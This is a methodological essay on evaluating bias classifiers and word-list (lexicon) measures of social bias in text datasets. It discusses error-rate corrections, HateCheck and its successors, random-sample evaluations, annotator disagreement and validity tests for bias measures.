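RoBERTa flagged 3% of the sentences in COPA, the test of causal reasoning. The correction estimates the share of biased sentences as (0.030 − 0.073) / (0.600 − 0.073), or −8%. A share can't be negative, and Lee and colleagues' method would cut the interval off at zero. RoBERTa's flags, like DeBERTa's on the same sentences, are therefore no real evidence that COPA contains bias.

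The same is true of nearly all the datasets on which the lexicon baseline scored so high. Pagliai and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate for their classifier, mT5, but its macro F1 and error rate, together with the class sizes, imply a rate of about 11% in English and 10% to 12% in the other languages. In nine of the ten datasets, mT5 flagged a smaller share of texts than that. They quote some prejudiced sentences, and their conclusion that all ten datasets contain bias may still be right. But the flagged shares don't support that conclusion.

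### Why borrowed error rates fail

The correction assumes that recall and the false-positive rate are the same in the old and new collections. Lee and colleagues prefer it to several alternatives because it remains valid when only the base rate changes, but for bias classifiers, other things usually change too.

SQuADv2, a set of encyclopedia passages with questions, is the clearest case. RoBERTa flagged 0.2% of its 1,204 passages, which is two or three. At a false-positive rate of 7.3%, it would have flagged about 87 even if none were biased. Its false-positive rate must be far lower on these passages than on online comments, presumably because encyclopedia prose contains few insults. COPA also had fewer flags than expected, 12 instead of 29. The −8% probably means that at least one of the borrowed rates is wrong.

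For the same reason, Alkhaled and colleagues can't be sure of the error rates they list for COPA and SQuADv2. About 20% of the flags on their own test set were wrong, and they take that share as a lower bound for both datasets. This would be right if the datasets differed from the test set only in having a smaller proportion of biased sentences, but a lower false-positive rate would reduce the share of wrong flags.

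Two or three flags don't show that SQuADv2 is free of bias. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes the same point about language-model judges that check customer-service agents for defects, concluding that a near-zero flag rate from a judge with low recall doesn't show how common the defects are. The bias classifier's recall may be lower on formal prose, where prejudice tends to be politely worded.

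*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) compares two kinds of correction. One assumes that a classifier's error rates are the same in every dataset, and the other assumes that a text with a given score is equally likely to be positive in every dataset. For RoBERTa's yes-or-no output, the second assumption means that 80% of flagged texts and 17% of unflagged texts are biased in every dataset. COPA's estimate would then be 0.03 × 0.80 + 0.97 × 0.17, or about 19%, whereas the first assumption gives −8% from the same 12 flags. Nobody can check either assumption without labels, and neither estimate is believable for sentences about flashlights and thank-you notes.

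The correction can also inflate a score. mT5 flagged 43.5% of the Dutch sentences, and correcting for its error rates on the Dutch validation data would raise this to about 64%. If many of those sentences are captions of people playing the flute, as the English original suggests, the corrected figure is further from the truth than the raw one.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that even with the right error rates, the estimated base rate is unstable if the recall r and the false-positive rate f are close together. Dividing by r − f multiplies any error in the flagged share. The multiplier is about 2 for RoBERTa. It is about 6 for the best keyword list that Prabhumoye and colleagues tried, which had a recall of 81% and a false-positive rate of 64%, so a 2-point error in the share of matches becomes a 12-point error in the estimated base rate. Wu and Resnick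 are also particularly concerned about classifiers based on lexicons and rules when the text changes, because a word list can't adapt to new vocabulary.

### Labelling a sample of each collection

Somebody has to label a sample from every collection, but using the classifier's flags to choose the texts reduces the work. mT5 flagged 101 of the 1,000 CoLA sentences that Pagliai and colleagues scored. Labelling all 101 would give the classifier's precision on the 1,000 sentences. Labelling a random 300 of the other 899 would help estimate how many biased sentences the classifier misses. If none of the 300 were biased, then probably no more than about 1% of the unflagged sentences, or nine of them, would be. A few people could label these 401 short sentences in an afternoon or two.

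At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues sample risky and widely viewed content more heavily each day, then weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. The weights keep the estimate representative despite the uneven sampling. They also measure their labeller's error rates on texts drawn in the same way, because error rates on a convenient collection of test cases may differ from those on the content users see.

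When bias is rare, measuring recall precisely takes many labeled texts. If 3% of texts are biased, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 30 biased ones, and a recall of 60% measured on those 30 has a margin of error of nearly 18 percentage points.

A labelled sample shows how often a classifier is wrong on a collection, but it usually contains too few examples of any one kind of sentence to show why. Researchers have built more targeted tests to find the causes of errors.

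### Unbiased sentences that contain listed words

A test for reliance on vocabulary needs two comparable sets of unbiased texts, one with words from the lexicon and one without. The difference between the classifier's false-positive rates on the two sets roughly measures how much it relies on those words. A lexicon that flags any match has a false-positive rate of 100% on the first set and 0% on the second. A classifier that has learned to rely on identity terms will fall somewhere in between.

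Majumdar and colleagues included unbiased texts that mention social groups in their benchmark so that a model couldn't succeed by treating any mention of a group as bias. One example complains that people take every black person for a criminal. It names a group and repeats a stereotype, but the writer objects to the stereotype.

The test texts should come from the collection being studied where possible, and the results should be reported separately for each word. An average over the whole list can hide that a classifier handles "atheist" well but fails on "gay".

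The test also needs biased texts that contain the same words, because a classifier that never flags anything gets a perfect score on unbiased sentences. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) found that SiftNinja, a commercial moderation service, wrongly flagged none of 315 neutral or positive statements about groups but missed 91% of the hateful sentences in the same test.

### Sentences that differ only in the group named

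A bias classifier should be tested on pairs of sentences that differ only in the identity term. If it flags a sentence about trans people but passes the same sentence about women, the identity term must have caused the difference. Comparing error rates across groups on ordinary text doesn't isolate this effect, because people also write different things about different groups.

Wang and Song turn this into a measure for more than two groups. For each template, they take the error for one group (1 if the model is wrong, 0 if it is right) and subtract the average error for the other six groups. They then average these differences over all templates. If a model fails to flag a hateful template only when the template names women, that template adds 1 to the total for women and −1/6 to the total for each other group.

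A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still treat groups differently. All four models that Wang and Song tested had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless sentences) above 95%. But changing the group changed Hy4's answer on 10.5% of the hateful templates, compared with 0.9% for MiniMax. Hy4's explanations also changed. In 22 of the 30 templates where it missed hate against women, it described the sentence as personal or as not targeting a group, but cited protected status for at least one other group in the same template.

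Adding a written definition can also create a gap. When Wang and Song gave the models HateCheck's definition, which lists national origin but not immigration status, Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 percentage points. Its stated reason for missing 13 sentences it had previously caught was that immigrants weren't on the list.

Older classifiers had larger gaps between groups. Röttger and colleagues trained a BERT model on the tweets that Davidson and colleagues had labelled. The model correctly classified 35% of the sentences about women, but 69% to 74% when the same sentences were about each of the other six groups. Perspective got about 80% right for every group, so the gap isn't inherent to the task.

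A paired test measures only equal treatment, so a lexicon that lists every group passes perfectly. Swapping the groups must also leave the right answer unchanged, but sometimes it doesn't. For example, "Women couldn't vote in Switzerland until 1971" is true, but the same sentence about men is false. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by writing templates for the purpose, though the resulting sentences are rather artificial.

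### HateCheck and its successors

Functional tests, an idea from software engineering, group test cases by the ability each one requires. HateCheck has 29 such tests, with 3,728 short English sentences in total. Röttger and colleagues chose the tests by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work against online hate. One interviewee complained that moderation systems flag people who quote someone to call them out.

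Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, such as threats, slurs and misspelled insults. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones as closely as possible. For example, one test includes "I love immigrants" because another includes "I hate immigrants". Results from late 2020 and early 2021 for seven of the harmless tests show how unevenly the errors are distributed.

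| Harmless test | BERT, wrongly flagged | Perspective, wrongly flagged | SiftNinja, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statements about a group | 79% | 16% | 0% |
| Positive statements about a group | 78% | 46% | 0% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 87% | 96% | 4% |
| Replies that quote hate to condemn it | 73% | 84% | 20% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 61% | 72% | 82% |
| Other meanings of a slur | 33% | 37% | 67% |
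| Profanity that isn't hateful | 1% | 2% | 0% |

Perspective did fairly well on neutral statements, so a test with only those would have missed its main weakness. It usually flagged hateful phrases even when the words around them reversed their meaning. It flagged all the sentences that used profanity to express hate and almost none that used it harmlessly, so it wasn't just matching swear words.

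Some of these results are out of date. Current models make far fewer errors on the same suite, as the 95% accuracies above show. Models were slowest to improve on replies that quote hate speech. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that the language model Llama 3, averaged over several definitions of hate speech, got 94% of these replies wrong, compared with 8% of the neutral statements. In Wang and Song's 2026 tests, MiniMax still got 16% of the replies wrong.

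*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the suite to ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs and other meanings of slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents of the English examples. Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) worked with native speakers to build *SEAHateCheck*, which covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese and omits the same two tests. Models had trouble with slang and with replies to hate speech in these languages. A good score on either of these suites does not measure how well a model handles reclaimed words, which are among the most common subjects of complaints about moderation in English.

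Failing a functional test reveals a weakness, but Röttger and colleagues caution that passing it shows only that this weakness didn't appear in one set of short sentences, typically 100 to 200 of them. Precision measured on the test suite isn't meaningful, since 69% of the sentences are hateful.

### A random sample of one day's tweets

In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how classifiers perform on text that nobody selected for being hateful or difficult. They started with nearly all the tweets from 24 hours in September 2022 and drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries where most tweets are in English. Three people labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral.

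On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. The classifiers tested included Perspective, openly available hate-speech models and two small language models. No cut-off gave the best classifier at least 50% on both precision and recall in any language or country.

The main comparison uses average precision, which summarises precision over all possible cut-offs. It was 87.2% on HateCheck and its multilingual version, 40% on existing research datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the usual tests greatly overestimate real performance, which is correct for anyone who has to act on the flags. But much of the drop comes from the lower base rate and not from harder text, because ranking texts in random order gives an average precision equal to the base rate. In English, random order would score about 69% on HateCheck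 and 0.4% on the tweets. Perspective scored 95.1% and 10.1%, so it did better on the tweets relative to chance.

The sample is most valuable for showing which errors matter in practice. Offensive tweets that weren't hateful made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in a typical language or country. Among the neutral tweets with high scores, Tonneau and colleagues found many that mentioned hate speech without endorsing it, including one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians subhuman. Quoted hate therefore causes errors on social media as well as in test suites. The study describes these errors but doesn't report their share.

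It also reports that moderators who reviewed the 1% of tweets with the highest scores would see 20% to 40% of the hateful ones in most languages and countries. To catch more than 80%, they would have to review at least a tenth of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English.

Even samples of 20,000 tweets contain few hateful ones, from 31 in Kenya to 430 in India, so the figures for individual countries are uncertain. The classifiers date from 2024 or earlier, and the language models had only 8 billion parameters, so today's best models might do much better. Even with perfect recall, they would still need a false-positive rate below 0.7% to reach 50% precision at this base rate.

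### Using a lexicon baseline as a diagnostic

A lexicon baseline is a useful point of comparison when the text is labelled. The simplest version flags any text that contains a listed word. Its precision and recall, measured on the same labels as the classifier's, show how much vocabulary alone can achieve. The imbalance ratio that Pagliai and colleagues used can't show this because it doesn't classify individual texts.

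Overall scores aren't enough, however. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 texts are biased. Of the 2,000 texts with a listed word, 200 are biased, and of the 8,000 without one, 100 are. The baseline flags all 2,000, so its precision is 10% and its recall is 67%. Two classifiers could then produce these results:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, all texts | 57% | 57% |
| False-positive rate, all texts | 11.5% | 11.5% |
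| Precision, all texts | 13% | 13% |
| Recall, texts with a listed word | 80% | 55% |
| False-positive rate, texts with a listed word | 60% | 30% |
| Recall, texts without a listed word | 10% | 60% |
| False-positive rate, texts without a listed word | 0.5% | 7.3% |

Classifiers A and B have the same overall score, but A does little more than a word list would, while using more compute. It flags most texts that contain a listed word, biased or not, and detects almost no bias in texts without one. B detects bias in texts without listed words, and is half as likely as A to wrongly flag a text that contains one.

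The baseline flags every text that contains a listed word, so its precision on those texts equals the share of them that are biased. A classifier has to exceed that precision to show that it uses anything besides the word. The baseline flags no texts without a listed word, so its recall on them is zero. Any biased text the classifier finds among them is an improvement, but its false positives offset some of that gain.

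If a list consists of slurs and most of its matches are abusive, a good classifier should flag most of them too, so high agreement with the list isn't necessarily a fault. The list also has to include the words the classifier reacts to. COPA's "the terrorist set off the bomb" apparently contains no word from bipol's lists, so the split would count the flag on it as independent of vocabulary, when the classifier may well have reacted to "terrorist". Researchers can check for this by training a simple model on the classifier's training data, using only word counts, and running it as a second baseline. The words it weights most heavily are in effect the list that a classifier could learn from that data.

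### When annotators disagree

All these rates are calculated on the assumption that the human labels are correct. Lee and colleagues state this assumption, and their method requires annotators to agree or settle their differences beforehand. Annotators often disagree about social bias, and this affects the scores more than one might expect.

If 300 of 10,000 texts are biased, a perfect classifier flags exactly those 300. If annotators miss a fifth of the biased texts and wrongly label 1% of the unbiased ones as biased, their biased label covers 240 biased texts and 97 unbiased ones. Measured against these labels, the perfect classifier has a precision of 240/300, or 80%, and a recall of 240/337, or 71%. No classifier could reliably score higher on these labels without learning the annotators' mistakes.

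Agreement figures need to be interpreted as carefully as accuracy figures. Annotators reached a kappa of 0.93 on HateCheck and 0.85 on SEAHateCheck, both very high for this subject. But the researchers wrote the sentences to be unambiguous and discarded cases on which annotators disagreed. Röttger and colleagues also left humour out of HateCheck, because whether a joke is hateful depends on a value judgement. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, whose posts were not written to be unambiguous, pairs of annotators agreed 82.4% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.45.

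All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the random tweets, but most of those tweets are plainly neutral, so the figure is a poor guide to agreement on the hateful ones. Tonneau and colleagues examined the hateful tweets separately and found that annotators had disagreed significantly more often on the ones the classifiers missed. In some of these misses, the classifier presumably gave the same label as the minority of annotators.

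Researchers can show how much annotator disagreement affects the error rates by calculating them twice, once with every text and once with only the texts on which all annotators agree. They can also score each annotator against the majority of the others, as if that person were a classifier. If the typical annotator has a precision of 75% by this measure, a classifier with 73% has almost no room to improve on those labels, and a two-point difference between classifiers probably isn't worth reporting.

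## When is a word list the right tool?

Researchers use word lists to compare large collections of text and to find sentences to check more closely. Neither task requires every match to be a case of prejudice, so lists are much better for these tasks than for judging whether a particular sentence is prejudiced, where they work badly.

### What word lists do well

Word lists are easy to inspect and need no labelled data, the two advantages that *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) names. A list also gives the same text the same score every time, whereas a company may change or withdraw a language model during a long study.

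Speed matters more as collections grow. Wahle, Vishnubhotla and colleagues (2025), in *Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion*, used lexicons and simple search patterns to label more than 400 million texts with 136 features, such as emotion words and mentions of body parts. At the speeds Majumdar and colleagues measured, one machine would need about 60 days to run RoBERTa-base on that many texts, and about seven and a half years to run Llama 3.1 70B with ten examples.

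Word lists can also be used in languages with little labelled text. *Learning and Evaluating Emotion Lexicons for 91 Languages* (2020) presents automatically generated lists, many with about two million entries. Those lists cover only emotions, so anyone who wants to count mentions of women or Muslims still needs a speaker of the language to choose the terms.

Wahle and colleagues argue that the choice of method depends on the question. They recommend a trained model for judging how angry one tweet is, but consider the share of anger words in each year's tweets a valid measure of whether American tweets became angrier over a decade. They cite a study of social media posts in which lexicon scores over time correlated above 0.9 with the true trend. According to *Emotion Granularity from Text* (2024), reaching that correlation requires averaging scores over at least 100 posts.

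A high correlation shows that two curves rise and fall together, but the lexicon's level can still be badly wrong. The same is true for bias. If a list has recall r and false-positive rate f, and neither changes between two years, then

change in share flagged = (r − f) × change in share biased

The best keyword list that Prabhumoye and colleagues tried flags offensive posts at a rate only 17 percentage points higher than inoffensive ones (r − f). If offensive posts rose from 10% to 20% of a collection, the share flagged would rise by only 1.7 points. That change is in the right direction, but the flagged share can move in the wrong direction if the error rates change. For example, a campaign against a slur would produce many posts that repeat the word to condemn it, so the count could rise while fewer people used it as an insult.

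### Counting who gets quoted

A count is close to what researchers want to know about representation. In *The Gender Gap Tracker*, Torabi Asr, Mazraeh and colleagues (2021) measured how often seven Canadian news sites quoted men and women. In about 613,000 articles from October 2018 to September 2020, women accounted for 29% of the quotes.

Counting "he" and "she" wouldn't have answered this question, because an article can mention a woman ten times without quoting her. The program finds quotations by their grammar, usually a speaker and a verb such as "says". It groups the names an article uses for one person, such as "Justin Trudeau" and "Mr. Trudeau", then looks up the name in databases that link names to gender. The researchers first tried to infer gender from pronouns, but the articles didn't use one for every person. The databases are a kind of word list, but the program uses them only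 after identifying the speaker.

To validate the program, an annotator marked the sources in 98 articles and a second annotator checked the work.

| | Women quoted | Men quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' count | 1,442 | 3,809 |
| Program's count | 1,104 | 3,346 |
| Precision | 94.6% | 87.7% |
| Recall | 64.6% | 76.5% |

The program missed about a third of the women and a quarter of the men. Because these omissions partly cancel out, it put women's share at 24.8%, compared with the annotators' 27.5%. The reported precision and recall imply a larger shortfall, of nearly five points. The sample may exaggerate the problem, since the researchers chose articles in which the program had found less than 30% women, and it had probably missed some women in those.

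Torabi Asr and colleagues also checked the 100 most-quoted men and women in each month, and found that only 0.1% of about 195,000 quotes had the wrong gender. One error counted the investment firm Raymond James as a man. They conclude that the true number of women's quotes is probably slightly lower than the published one. However, the lower recall for women reduces the published number, and this effect is much larger.

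An earlier hand count of 1,467 Canadian stories and broadcast segments also found that women were quoted 29% of the time, which gives that figure some support. Neither count shows that journalists are prejudiced, because men held 71% of the seats in parliament and reporters have to quote politicians. Articles written only by women had 34% female sources, compared with 25% for those written only by men. Reporters' choices may therefore matter too, although men and women may also cover different topics.

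### Measuring associations with GenBiT

*GenBiT* (Sengupta, Maher and colleagues, 2021) describes a Microsoft tool that applies Bordia and Bowman's co-occurrence method to several languages. Its lists contain only words that by definition refer to a person of one gender, which excludes entries such as "old" and "love". The English lists have 230 male and 231 female terms. The Russian lists have 679 and 1,406, partly because linguists added the different grammatical forms of each word.

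Grammatical gender inflated GenBiT's early scores. In French, a polite waiter is "poli" and a polite waitress is "polie", so a simple count would associate "polie" with women. The tool now reduces both to one form before counting. It also leaves ambiguous pronouns out of the non-English lists, because in many languages the word for "she" can also refer to an object, such as a table.

Sengupta and colleagues tested the tool by adding known imbalances to a balanced set of sentences. The balanced versions scored between 0.16 and 0.19. Versions with 43% and 56% male words both scored 0.31, and one with 64% scored 0.48. The tool therefore responds to the size of an imbalance in either direction, at least on sentences written for the test.

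Balancing the number of male and female words doesn't necessarily balance the associations. When the researchers added synthetic text to a sample of English news commentary, the share of male words fell from 82% to 58%, but the bias score fell only from 1.27 to 1.26. Scores also can't be compared across languages. The researchers' threshold for moderate to high bias is 0.30 in English and 1.00 in Italian.

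### Finding sentences for a second check

A word list can be useful even if most of its matches are harmless, as long as a person or a model checks them afterwards. Recall then matters more than precision, because the second check never covers the sentences the list missed. If a list finds 67% of the biased sentences and the second check recognises 80% of those, the two together find 54%.

Sobhani and Delany (2024), in *Towards Fairer NLP Models*, use identity terms this way to pick test sentences from an existing dataset instead of writing artificial ones. Görge and colleagues use them to find possible stereotypes in training text. They asked GPT-4.1 for unambiguous group terms that weren't names and didn't depend on stereotypes, which rules out "nurse" as a female term. Fifteen runs produced 1,154 female and 1,358 male terms. The researchers took the 324 pairs most frequent in their text,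 and one of them reviewed these by hand and kept 142. The rejected words included "manager", which the model had listed as male.

The gender list matched 509,658 sentences in a 50-million-token sample of news, encyclopedia articles and web pages. One language model marked potential stereotypes among them, a larger one checked for linguistic signs such as generalisation, and a formula combined those signs into a score. The pipeline removed the 13,452 sentences that scored above a cut-off, or 2.6% of the matches, whereas filtering by the list alone would have removed them all.

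The second check makes many mistakes. On 134 hand-labelled sentences, the first model alone was 69% accurate, and adding the score raised this to 80%. But the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on those same sentences, so accuracy on new sentences is probably lower. On 150 age-related sentences that the first model had marked as stereotypes, the best cut-off gave a precision of 62% and a recall of 64.5%.

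These figures give little information about what the word list missed. Görge and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a generalisation that refers to women only by an insult, or one that spans two sentences, as in "She is a woman. They are known to be bad drivers."

A word list for finding sentences that may contain stereotypes should be longer than one for measuring representation. Extending the gender lists beyond about 30 words changed Görge and colleagues' representation score by less than 0.00001, because a few common words dominate the counts. But a rare term may be the only clue that a sentence contains a stereotype.

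Lists are much worse for rewriting text. To balance the groups, the researchers tried replacing group words with random words from another group's list. A reviewer judged the result correct for 40 of 100 sentences about gender and only 6 of 100 about religion. When language models chose most of the replacements and checked the results, the figures rose to 77 for gender and 46 for religion.

### Judging a single sentence

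People who build lexicons also warn against using them on single sentences. Mohammad (2020), in *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment*, describes creating several widely used emotion lexicons, and also co-wrote Wahle and colleagues' study. Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026), in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, state that models trained on labelled sentences are much more accurate than word lists at this task.

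In one annotated example, someone asks everybody who believes in a god to leave so that the meeting can continue "for the grown ups only". Annotators gave it the lowest possible rating for how competent it makes religious people look, though it contains no insult that a word list could match. Such ratings are also difficult for language models to predict. On a seven-point scale for trust, GPT-4o matched the annotators' average rating 43% of the time, compared with 22% for always choosing the most common rating.

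*Towards a science of human stories* (2017), which uses a word list to trace emotion through novels, warns that such methods usually do worse than random on individual sentences. It scores passages of 10,000 words instead. This evidence concerns sentiment, but prejudice depends on how words fit together at least as much as sentiment does.

### Tests for a bias measure

Bommasani and Liang turn their definition of bias, a divergence between observed and reference associations, into a general method called DivDist. It has three steps:

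1. Measure how strongly the target, such as "scientist", is associated with each group.
2. Divide each result by the total, so that the shares add up to 1.
3. Add up the differences between these shares and the reference shares.

For text, the first step can be a count. The program takes three-sentence passages that mention the target, and counts a passage for a group if it contains a word from that group's list and none from any other group's. With counts x and y for two groups and an equal split as the reference, the result is

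|x/(x + y) − 1/2| + |y/(x + y) − 1/2| = |x − y| / (x + y)

This is bipol's imbalance ratio for two groups, but calculated from pooled counts instead of averaged over texts, because Bommasani and Liang treat bias as a pattern across a whole collection.

Eight tests have been proposed for deciding whether to trust a bias measure. The lexicon baseline does badly on most of them if its score is supposed to measure prejudice.

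| Test | What it asks | Lexicon baseline as a measure of prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Are the results plausible? | No: a set of grammar examples scores 0.958 |
| Content validity | Does the formula match the definition? | No: it ignores what a text claims |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other credible measures? | Apparently not: in most datasets, texts that a classifier flags score lower than the full set |
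| Predictive validity | Does it predict related outcomes, such as who works in which job? | Pagliai and colleagues report no test |
| Hypothesis validity | Can it help answer research questions? | Poorly: removing every prejudiced text can leave it unchanged |
| Consequential validity | Does its use have good effects? | Doubtful: C4's word list removed many harmless pages |
| Agreement between annotators | Do different people reach the same judgement? | Not applicable: the count involves no judgement |
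| Sensitivity | Is it stable when the settings change? | Mixed: removing four words raised one pooled ratio from 0.30 to 0.40 |

A pooled count works much better as a measure of representation. Its formula matches the definition of representation, GenBiT's scores rose when researchers added an imbalance, and the Gender Gap Tracker's results were within a few points of a hand count.

Bommasani and Liang's evidence for counting is encouraging but limited. For eight occupations in Wikipedia, automatic counts and human judgements had a rank correlation of 0.90 for three-sentence passages and 0.73 for single sentences. Two of the eight were "businessman" and "businesswoman", which are easy cases. When they cut each group's list to three words, the results still had a correlation of 0.85 with the originals. This test is less demanding than Antoniak and Mimno's, which compared lists from different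 sources.

Even a valid measure of bias in a dataset may be a poor predictor of bias in the models trained on it. Görge and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on their corrected text, and the models didn't consistently do better on bias benchmarks. In some cases, fine-tuning on the uncorrected text worked as well or better.

### What to report with a lexicon score

A lexicon score needs a stated target and a reference value. "Women's share of quotes, compared with half" is specific enough to check, while "gender bias" could mean representation, association or prejudice.

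Researchers should publish the whole list, with the number of terms for each group and the rules for including them. Readers can then spot problems such as the one in Rinki and colleagues' South Asian lexicon, which has more terms for women than for men.

Someone should also read a random sample of matches for each group. If 180 of 200 matches refer to the group, precision is 90%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Each group needs its own sample because unequal error rates distort the comparison. Suppose a list finds 1,000 matches for each gender, but only 95% of the male matches and 80% of the female matches are correct. The collection looks balanced, but women account for only 46% of the correct matches.

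The last figure to report is the number of texts that contain no listed word. In one of GenBiT's English samples, this was 22,733 of 23,995 texts, so any score based on the list described only about 5% of the sample. *Emotion Granularity from Text* gives such texts a score of zero, while bipol apparently leaves them out. If researchers publish the number, readers can recalculate an average with or without those texts.
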